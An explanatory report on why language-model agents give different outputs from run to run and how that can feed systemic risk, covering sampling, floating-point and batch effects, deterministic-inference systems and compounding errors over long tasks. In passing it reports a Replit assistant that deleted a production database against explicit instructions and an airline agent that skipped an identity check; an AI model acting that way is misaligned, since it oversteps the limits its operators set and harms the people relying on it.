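# Nondeterminism and systemic risk when language models act autonomously at scale

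## What an agent is, and what nondeterminism and systemic risk mean

A large language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given text. In a chatbot, the output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop, without a person approving each step. Software around the model treats the output as an instruction, carries it out with a tool (a database query, a payment, an email), adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, gives everyday examples. GitHub's Copilot agent takes on a programming task and proposes changes to the code. A customer-support agent can look up an order, issue a credit or pass the case to a human.

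Nondeterminism means that an agent can do different things when given the same request twice. In a chatbot this is mostly harmless, since the answers usually differ only in wording. But an agent with access to customer accounts may give one customer a refund and refuse another with the same complaint. Systemic risk, a concept older than AI, is the risk that a failure spreads or occurs in many places at once and harms the whole system, not only the part where it began. Whether nondeterminism adds to systemic risk depends on several steps between one agent's varying behavior and a system-wide failure.

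### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A model works in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token on the list, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

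Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose a customer tells the support agent that her parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy version of this situation, with invented scores for four possible next tokens: look up the order (2.5), escalate to a human (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). (A real model would write a tool's name as several tokens, and two runs would diverge at the first token that differs.) The columns below use the same scores at different temperatures.

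| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Another piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it always selects the lookup. A sampling decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 selects the lookup, 0.637 to 0.839 the escalation, 0.839 to 0.981 the question, and anything higher the denial. About one draw in 52 is therefore a denial, made before anything has checked the order. At temperature 2 the rate is one in 13, and at 0.5 it is roughly one in 1,260. Cutting the temperature from 2 to 0.5 makes a denial about a hundred times rarer but still possible.

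At temperature zero the formula would require a division by zero, so the software usually skips the random draw and takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Small numerical differences on a provider's servers can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Greedy decoding can also make the text repetitive. Operators can also trim the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 3, the denial in the toy example could never be drawn, which helps if the customer's claim is valid but causes an error if it should be denied.

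The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of only twenty tokens, so nobody can list an agent's possible outputs in advance and check each one.

### The agent loop

This token-by-token process runs inside a second, slower loop, which Hydari and Iqbal write as a cycle of state, output, action, observation and new state. For the missing parcel, the state consists of the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy and account history that the software has retrieved, the list of available tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database, the clock and the support queue. The software turns part of this state into text and passes it to the model. The model and decoder produce an output, perhaps a short line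 in a fixed format that names the lookup tool and the order number. A parser converts that line into an action. The order system executes the action and returns the observation that the courier marked the parcel as delivered on Tuesday. The software adds the observation to the state, and the next round begins. A refund, if there is one, may come in the third or fourth round.

A different token usually changes a phrase in a chatbot's answer, but in the support agent's output it can change which tool is called, and then the observation and the next round. Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to token sampling. The courier may have updated its record between two runs, a lookup may time out, or the retrieval software may fetch a different page of the policy. Two runs that begin with the same customer message may therefore start from different states. The definition of nondeterminism refers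 to the same *visible* request because the customer and the support manager see only the message, though a specialist who could see the whole state might find that the inputs differed.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, contrasts language-model agents with earlier autonomous systems, which were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules. If an old refund script had the rule "pay if the parcel is ten days late", anyone could read the rule and work out what the script would do, even if the script was a bad one.

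### Deterministic, reproducible, predictable, reliable

"Deterministic", "reproducible", "predictable" and "reliable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is reproducible if someone can repeat a run exactly by fixing all its conditions. It is predictable if someone can foresee what it will do without running it, and reliable if it does its task every time.

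A sampling agent can have the second property without the first. Computers typically draw random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, gives both the same seed and lets them sample. On a matching set-up, they should write the same text, token for token. A company that rents its model from a provider has less control. Some providers offer a seed setting but promise only a best effort to reproduce outputs, because the systems behind the service can change. An exact replay of last week's refund also requires logs of the context and tool results from that run.

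The generator is deterministic but unpredictable in practice, because its designers want its output to look random. Conversely, outcomes that are unpredictable individually can have a predictable total. Nobody can foresee which customer the toy agent will turn away at temperature 1, but over 10,000 such draws the number of denials will be close to 190. Insurers depend on this kind of predictability, and it matters a lot once agents run in large numbers.

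Customers mostly want reliability, which determinism does not guarantee. A support agent running at temperature zero with an outdated refund policy in its context will turn down the same valid claim every time. Its behavior is deterministic, reproducible, and predictable to anyone who knows about the old policy, but it is wrong. A second agent that words each reply differently and sometimes asks a question first, but always pays the right amount, is nondeterministic yet reliable for this task.

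Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the stricter definition that engineers apply to machines, under which a system is reliable if it performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. "The agent gets 98 percent of refunds right" becomes a claim about reliability in this sense only when someone specifies what counts as a failure, which customers and tools the figure covers, and how long it holds. A new model version or a changed prompt may invalidate the evidence, and the operator then has to retest the affected parts. Pan and colleagues also consider a system reliable when it recognises that it has insufficient grounds for a decision and hands the case to a human. More debatably, they count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure. The customer still receives the right refund, but an agent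 that reached the right amount by luck may well get the next claim wrong.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and car-making to split reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad failures are. The paper keeps all four separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes. It uses "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, which differs from the everyday sense above.

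### Systemic risk in finance, engineering and EU law

Systemic risk has a fairly exact meaning, which comes from finance. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote the guidance for the G20 governments after the financial crisis. Under this definition, a collapse in an asset's price is not systemic, even if its owners lose a lot of money, unless some financial service breaks down too. The underlying problem is that each bank manages its own risk and return and has little incentive to consider the harm its failure would do to everyone else.

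The report also describes two ways distress becomes systemic. Small institutions can matter as a group because they get into distress at the same time, and distress in one institution can make distress in others more likely. Poledna, writing on financial networks, warns against confusing systemic risk with the risk that a single borrower defaults, which is what lenders mainly look at.

Engineers and network scientists treat the two routes separately. Helbing's 2013 *Nature* article, *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, defined systemic risk by the second route alone, as the risk of failures that depend on one another and cascade through a network, as opposed to statistically independent ones. A small local fault in such a network can in principle cause damage that grows without limit as the network grows. Reliability engineers call the first route common-cause failure. The NRC,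 the US regulator of nuclear power, applies the term when two or more components fail or degrade within a certain period because of a single shared cause. Helbing's definition would leave this out, since the components need not affect each other. That would be a serious omission for agents, because thousands of them can run on one model.

Suppose ten thousand copies of the refund support agent each occasionally sample a bad output, on different days and for different customers. The company loses some money, but the failures aren't systemic. A common-cause failure would occur if the model's provider shipped an update that made the model misread a common date format, and every copy started refusing valid claims on the same morning, at every company that uses the model. A cascade could start with one agent mistakenly writing "suspected fraud" in a customer's record. A billing agent then treats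 the note as fact and freezes the account, and a third agent cancels her open orders.

When agents' errors share a cause, multiplying their failure rates can also underestimate the risk. If a support agent approves 5 percent of bad claims and a second agent that checks the first also misses 5 percent, only one bad claim in 400 would get through if their errors were independent. If both agents run on the same model and fail on the same claims, the figure could be as high as one in 20. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, and conclude that simply multiplying the failure rates is not valid.

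The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk differently. The definitions in the Act as first adopted, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, set three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The last condition is close to the engineers' idea, but the first is not. If an unremarkable model handled requests for ten thousand refund desks and failed at all of them on the same morning, that would be a textbook common-cause failure, but it would probably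 fall outside the Act's definition because the harm is not specific to frontier capabilities. This report uses the term in its engineering and financial sense, which includes both routes.

### From a varying token to a system-wide failure

The argument that nondeterministic agents create systemic risk depends on four claims: agents' output varies, their access to other systems lets that output have effects, high volume makes rare errors frequent, and shared models and connections make errors system-wide. Any of these claims can be false.

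The first link breaks when the variation affects only the wording, as when every version of the support agent's output leads to the same lookup and the same refund. The link also weakens at low temperature, as the toy table shows.

The harm a language model can do directly depends on which systems it can access. With access to a payment system, for example, it can make a wrong payment as well as write a wrong sentence. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which caused harm because the passenger believed it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. That harm didn't depend on anyone believing what the assistant said. A support agent that can only draft replies for a human colleague to send is closer to the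 Air Canada case, because a person has to accept its mistake before it does harm.

The number of errors depends on the error rate and the number of runs. At 10,000 runs a day, an error that occurs once in a thousand runs happens about ten times a day, and one that occurs once in ten million runs happens about once in three years. Even the more frequent error may be tolerable if each instance is small and someone can reverse it.

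The final link is the most doubtful, at least as a consequence of nondeterminism. Random draws differ from copy to copy, so the errors they produce tend to scatter over customers and days. Removing the randomness would not remove a flaw that all copies share. It could even make the failures coincide, because every copy would then give the same wrong answer to the same claim. A cascade can also start without a language model. In 2010, high-speed share-trading programs reacted to one another in a spiral and helped cause the "flash crash", a 15-minute collapse of the US stock market that cost about one trillion dollars, according to SIPRI. The connections between those programs would have mattered even if each program by itself had been fully repeatable.

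## Why the same request produces different outputs

Random token sampling is the best-known reason an agent's output varies from run to run, but there are others. Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes by the layer of the system where they arise, and the table below adapts their scheme. Fixing the random seed addresses only one of these layers.

| Layer | What can differ between two runs | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What would remove it |
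|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw behind each token | Yes, if everything else matches | A fixed seed, or greedy decoding |
| Numerical computation and serving | Rounding errors in the token scores | No | Doing the arithmetic in the same order every time |
| Model version and routing | The version of the model, or the parts of it that process a token | No | A fixed version, plus control over the arithmetic |
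| Assembled context | Retrieved documents, memory, policies, list of tools | No | Saving and reusing the exact context |
| Live tools and data | Database entries, web pages, the clock, timeouts | No | Recorded or simulated tool results |

A seed fixes only the random draw, but the sampled token also depends on the probabilities. In the toy refund example at temperature 1, the order lookup has a probability of 0.6370, so a draw of 0.6369 selects it. If a rounding error lowers that probability to 0.6368, the same draw selects the escalation.

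A company that rents its model may also get a different one from one week to the next, because cloud providers may update a model without renaming it or announcing the change (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*). OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" alongside its seed setting, which helps customers notice such changes but doesn't prevent them. Outputs can also vary within one version. A mixture-of-experts model contains specialized sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this routing need not be random, since the same input can go to the same experts every time if the weights and the other requests processed with it stay the same. On a busy server, however, those other requests keep changing, so the experts may change too.

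Retrieved documents and outside systems can differ between two runs of the refund agent, and a seed has no effect on them either. The software around the model can add variation. After a timeout, for example, it may retry, use another tool or hand the case to a human.

The numerical layer can change the output even at temperature zero, with the same model, the same context and no tools.

### Floating-point addition depends on order

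Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Because the digits are limited, almost any addition may involve rounding, and the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

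(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The usual format keeps about sixteen digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing, and subtracting 1e20 then leaves zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. In a less extreme test from the article, adding eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals. The correct total is zero, and all 102 are within 10^−16 of it.

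Language models usually compute with numbers rounded to only a few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. Each token's score comes from long chains of sums, and because of rounding, adding the numbers in a different order can shift the score slightly. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, this can change the output only when the top tokens are close. In one of the paper's examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the rest of the answer followed from that word.

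Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the processors that run most large models), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is small and reasons at length before it answers. Across the set-ups, its accuracy on AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Its accuracy on MATH500, a larger set, varied by only about 1 point, so the small number of problems in AIME'24 probably explains part of the larger variation there.

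With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared, and on MATH500 it fell to 0.12 points. The extra precision makes rounding less likely to reverse the ranking of two tokens, but doesn't rule it out. It also takes more memory, so the researchers built a version that stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32.

### Server load changes the order

Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, but outputs also differ on the same hardware. A common but disputed explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads, or small strands of computation, at the same time. If each thread's result is added to the sum as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which thread finishes first, and that can change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem this way, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence of theirs to dispute it.

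The lab's first piece of evidence is that a GPU can multiply the same two large matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time, even though it uses floating-point numbers and many threads. The order in which threads finish matters only if a program uses "atomic" additions, which add partial results to a shared total as they arrive. The forward pass, which computes token scores from the text so far, typically uses none. With enough rows of numbers to process, each GPU core can add up a whole row by itself. When several cores have to share a sum, the software can combine their partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The server therefore produces the same outputs whenever it processes the same set of requests.

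To use a GPU efficiently, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size changes constantly with the load. The software divides up the work differently depending on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rows of four numbers and two processors. If the batch contains one row, each processor adds two of the numbers and the software then adds the two subtotals. If it contains four rows, each processor adds up whole rows from left to right.

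Suppose a computer adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4, rounding each result to three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 1,230, because rounding removes each 4. Adding in pairs gives 1,230 and 8, and their sum of 1,238 rounds to 1,240. The customer's request was the same in both cases, and the order of addition differed only because of how busy the server was.

The result here depends on the size of the batch, not on the text of other customers' requests. Customers cannot see or control how many requests arrive at the same moment, so the server looks random to them. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this variation in batch size is the main reason nearly all such services give varying outputs at temperature zero, and it affects other processors as well as GPUs.

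The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so most of the variation must have come from later splits among the 992. When the lab switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

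Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern across many prompts. They ran 350 requests on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a server handling several at once. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, the two texts usually had almost no matching tokens at the same positions, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

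Outputs can differ in wording without differing in substance. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and Joshi and colleagues note that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, are often much more stable than the text around them. But sometimes the substance changes too. Zhao and colleagues cite measurements on hosted models in which the gap between the best and worst scores from repeated, supposedly deterministic runs reached 70 percent.

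### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab made the outputs identical by rewriting the kernels to add each request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The three operations in a typical model that involve sums needed new kernels.

- **Normalization**, which rescales the numbers between steps, was the easiest. Each row always goes to a single core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
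- **Matrix multiplication** needs one fixed way of cutting up the matrices for every batch size. This cost about 20 percent of the speed of Nvidia's standard library.
- **Attention**, through which each token draws on the tokens before it, was the hardest, because its sums grow with the text and the server may process a text in one go or in pieces. With 1,000 earlier tokens and room for four parallel blocks, standard software makes four blocks of 250, but under a different load it may make a different number. The new kernel fixes the size of the blocks, so there are always three of 256 and one of 232.

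The lab measured the overall slowdown on one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The lab had not seriously tried to optimize the kernels, so these figures don't show the smallest possible slowdown.

Later measurements were less encouraging. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, generating one more token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. The slower kernels also delay responses for customers who don't need deterministic output, because all requests in a batch go through the same kernels. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for a batch of eleven simultaneous requests, and 415 when one of the eleven required deterministic output.

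### LLM-42, CoRun and Vosti

Three research systems from 2026 try to provide repeatable outputs at a lower cost or with a stronger guarantee.

**LLM-42** (January 2026) uses what its developers call verified speculation. The server first generates tokens with the standard fast kernels. For each request that needs deterministic output, it then runs recent tokens through the model again in blocks of a fixed size, so the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the second pass gives the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If, for example, the fourth token differs, the server keeps the first three, takes the fourth from the second pass and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, because tiny errors in them could affect later tokens. Checking takes much less time per token than generating, since the model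 can process a whole block in parallel.

When one of eleven requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the standard server's 931. Larger blocks of tokens make each check more efficient, but an early mismatch then wastes more work. In tests by Gond and colleagues, regenerating tokens added about 7 percent more work with blocks of 32 tokens and 46 percent with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small blocks from several requests together. The method suits services where only a few requests, such as audits or regression tests, need to be repeatable.

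**CoRun** (August 2026) keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. Most standard kernels process a request the same way wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore generates tokens in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, and fills empty places with dummy tokens. Prompts differ too much in length for this, so it processes each new prompt separately. It also ties the random number generator to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so a request that moves keeps its own sequence of draws.

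On three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The gain depends on a full batch. With only one active request, padding the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant kernels. In another test, it only processed prompts for the first 30 seconds and generated no further tokens during that time. CoRun suits large offline jobs in which every request has to be deterministic, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, but would be a poor choice for a support desk with uneven traffic.

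The evidence that CoRun's outputs are repeatable is a proof, which assumes the kernels behave as described, and a small test. The test used 32 prompts per model, with at most 8 output tokens each, and every output matched. But the Feynman texts also matched for their first 102 tokens, so a test of 8 tokens could easily miss outputs that diverge later.

Published results conflict on how fast LLM-42 is when all requests need to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues, who developed it, found it faster than an existing batch-invariant system on all but one of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues, who developed CoRun, found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. The two groups used different models and serving software, and the choice of model seems to matter. In the CoRun paper, LLM-42 discarded 18 percent of its fast tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters, 24 percent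 on one with 32 billion and 45 percent on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The last figure may be partly because a small rounding error can send a token to different experts, which changes the computation itself.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) addresses what a server varies besides batch size. The server may split a long prompt into pieces, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request or compute them again. Agents are especially exposed to this because each round of the loop adds to the same text. *Vosti* therefore defines determinism for the whole system. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state must get exactly the same token scores at every position, however the server processes them.

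Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, against this definition. The standard is strict: a difference in the last digit of one score counts as a failure, even if the chosen token stays the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration failed some comparisons of each type. In one configuration, the scores for tokens generated one at a time matched the scores for the same tokens processed as a block in only 5 of 384 cases. The researchers accept that such mismatches need not be bugs for the purposes those modes serve.

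Vosti selects its kernels and their settings at startup and doesn't change them while running. Its developers also wrote machine-checked proofs that neither scheduling nor the reuse of stored results affects the scores. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes but processed prompts more slowly, so it suits work with long outputs. In simulated agent sessions, where generation took over 90 percent of the time, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but SGLang's deterministic modes were faster than Vosti. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models.

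### What deterministic inference would not solve

Deterministic inference helps engineers find out why a model produced a particular output. If a company edits its support agent's prompt and a test then gives a different answer, its engineers can rule out server load. After an incident, they can reproduce the output by rerunning the model on the saved context, then change one thing at a time to find what led to it. Determinism can also help in training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. When the generating and training software computed slightly different probabilities, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, though a standard statistical correction also worked.

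Making a model's outputs repeatable doesn't let anyone predict what an agent will do with a new input. Repeatability covers only identical inputs, which are rare in a live service because a context that includes the date or an order number is new almost every time. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. Joshi and colleagues gave 17 models a set of classification questions in their original form and in reworded versions with the same correct answers, some of them designed to confuse. With greedy decoding, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was only about 80 percent of its accuracy on the originals. With repeatable arithmetic, each of those errors would recur whenever the model received the same input, but a company still wouldn't know in advance which wordings cause them.

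CoRun and Vosti both guarantee identical outputs only for the same model, hardware and software, so a provider that installs new GPUs may change the outputs again. The guarantee also covers only the model, so even a deterministic agent may act differently, as it should, when a tool returns something new.

Determinism also doesn't make an answer right, as the agent with the outdated refund policy showed. Qin and colleagues point out that even a system that outputs the same meaningless token every time would satisfy their definition.

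### The case for variability

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism as a goal. In their view, a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a system that always returns the same one hides the model's uncertainty. They argue that this conceals some of the model's abilities, cuts off alternative lines of reasoning and makes safety test results look better than they should. They accept deterministic inference for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training, but not as the norm for evaluating and deploying models.

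A rewording experiment compared greedy decoding with sampling. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling at temperature 0.7, where the most frequent answer counted. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy less with sampling. For Claude, accuracy on reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals with greedy decoding, depending on the task, and 85% to 91% with sampling.

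This comparison doesn't support the conclusion. One method gets ten attempts and a vote while the other gets a single attempt, so the voting may explain much of the gain. The comparison also tests greedy decoding, which is not the same as deterministic inference. A server with repeatable arithmetic can still sample ten answers from ten different seeds and take a vote, and repeating the test with those seeds will produce the same ten answers. The small test of CoRun used sampling, at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, and its outputs were still identical.

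The argument is even weaker as a defense of rounding errors. If a model assigns two tokens about the same probability, sampling selects each about half the time, so the split shows that the model has no clear preference. With greedy decoding on an ordinary server, the split depends on the batch sizes that occur. The 992-to-8 result in the Feynman test reflects the server's load during the test, and nobody could infer the model's confidence from it. Joshi and colleagues themselves want the variation in a model's answers to reflect its real uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numerical noise, and repeatable arithmetic would help with that.

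In the toy refund example, greedy decoding always selects the order lookup, so a test at temperature zero would never produce the denial that about one customer in 52 gets at temperature 1. A company whose agent samples in live use therefore has to test it by sampling many times. With repeatable arithmetic and a saved seed, its engineers could then reproduce each wrongful denial and look for the cause.

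## How a small difference becomes a different action

One token can change the outcome of a whole task. Suppose the support agent runs twice on the message from the customer whose parcel never arrived. In both runs, it looks up the order and finds that the courier marked the parcel as delivered on Tuesday. The model then writes a line about what to check next. After the words "I should look at the", it gives the token "delivery" a probability of 41 percent and "customer" 40 percent. The two runs continue with different tokens because of a random draw or, under greedy decoding, a rounding error.

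| Round | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order: delivered on Tuesday | Looks up the order: delivered on Tuesday |
| 2 | Opens the delivery photo: the parcel is at the wrong house | Opens the customer's history: two earlier claims this year |
| 3 | Reads the policy on misdelivery: pay if the photo proves it | Reads the policy on repeat claims: send the third one to a human |
| 4 | Issues the refund | Escalates |

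Neither run contains an obvious mistake. Each action is sensible given what the model had read by then, and each final decision follows a real policy. If the agent had also opened the photo in run B, it might have paid. A company that wants both runs to end the same way could require the agent to make both checks before it decides, so that the token would change only their order.

This is path dependence, in which the agent's earlier actions determine which situations it meets later. It limits what tests of single steps can establish. Engineers could save the state in which the photo shows the wrong house, run the next step fifty times and get the right policy every time. They could do the same for the state with two earlier claims. But the company still wouldn't know how many customers with this complaint get their money, because that depends on how often the agent reaches each state. Engineers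 also can't save every state. With three plausible actions in each of ten rounds, there are 59,049 possible paths, and some lead through mistakes that nobody thought of testing.

Checking only the final result can miss a skipped step. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has quoted a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the run would pass a test of the outcome.

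Some evidence suggests that deviations accumulate within a run. TinyFish, a software vendor, describes in its newsletter a February 2026 study that compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same tasks. After a step away from the standard solution, another such step was about 23 percentage points more likely. The successful and failed runs looked statistically alike for the first half of the task, and a measurable difference appeared only after about three quarters. These figures are secondhand, and they don't prove that one deviation causes the next, since a single odd tool result could cause several.

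### Compounding over many steps

The usual argument that long tasks are risky is a multiplication. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then

P(task succeeds) = p^n

At 99 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37 percent of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
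| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The formula's assumptions rarely hold for agents. One failure doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent can notice and repair it. If the support agent mistypes an order number, the database returns "not found" and the agent can try again. Suppose it makes an error in 1 percent of steps but repairs four out of five. The rate of unrepaired errors is then 0.2 percent per step, and a task of 100 steps succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues injected timeouts and other tool faults with a probability of 20 percent, and most models performed almost as well as they did without the faults. But a timeout comes with an error message, while an agent that refunds the wrong order may get no sign of the mistake.

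Steps also depend on each other. If the model misreads a date in round two, it will probably use the wrong date in round five. By itself, this clustering of errors makes long tasks fail less often than the formula predicts. Suppose each of two steps fails in 10 percent of runs. Both steps succeed in 81 percent of runs if the failures are independent, and in 90 percent if the failures always occur in the same runs. Long tasks fail more often than the formula predicts only if the error rate per step rises, for example because a small early slip makes a serious mistake more likely later.

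In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success changes with task length. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and recorded 23,392 runs. Average success was 76 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60 percent on tasks of up to half an hour, and about 50 percent on tasks of up to two hours. It then levelled off, at 52 percent on longer tasks.

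Scores fell much more with task length for software work than for document work. On a measure that gives partial credit, software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, and document tasks from 0.74 to 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of steps an agent needs, which a person's working time predicts poorly. A document task that takes someone 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

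Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than the multiplication formula predicts and attribute this to linked errors, but their evidence is weak. They assume that long tasks take about four times as many steps as short ones, so a model's success rate on long tasks should equal its rate on short ones raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33 percent, and the actual rate was 22 percent. But eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, had a predicted rate of about 30 percent and an actual rate of 63 percent.

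The paper's main practical advice is to divide a long task into short pieces and restart the agent for each. It estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80 to 93 percent, its rate on short tasks. But if four pieces all have to succeed, 93 percent per piece gives only about 75 percent for the whole task. Dividing the task helps if something checks each piece and repeats the ones that failed.

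The paper also reports that the strongest models "melt down" most often, with a rate of 19 percent for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks. The researchers detect meltdowns from the entropy of the last five tool calls, which measures how evenly the calls are spread over different tools. The threshold is equivalent to using at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, runs a test and writes a report could meet it while working normally, but an agent stuck repeating one call never would. DeepSeek V3 completed about 80 percent of the longest tasks, so the finding may show only that stronger models use more varied tools.

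In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a decline that does fit the formula. The per-step success rate rises with model size but levels off below 100 percent. Giving the model less of the earlier text made the decline steeper, which suggests that the number of steps, rather than the growing context, caused it. Mittal projects a 24 percent success rate for 100-step production tasks. Under the formula, that corresponds to about 98.6 percent per step, which would look excellent in a single-step test.

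### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

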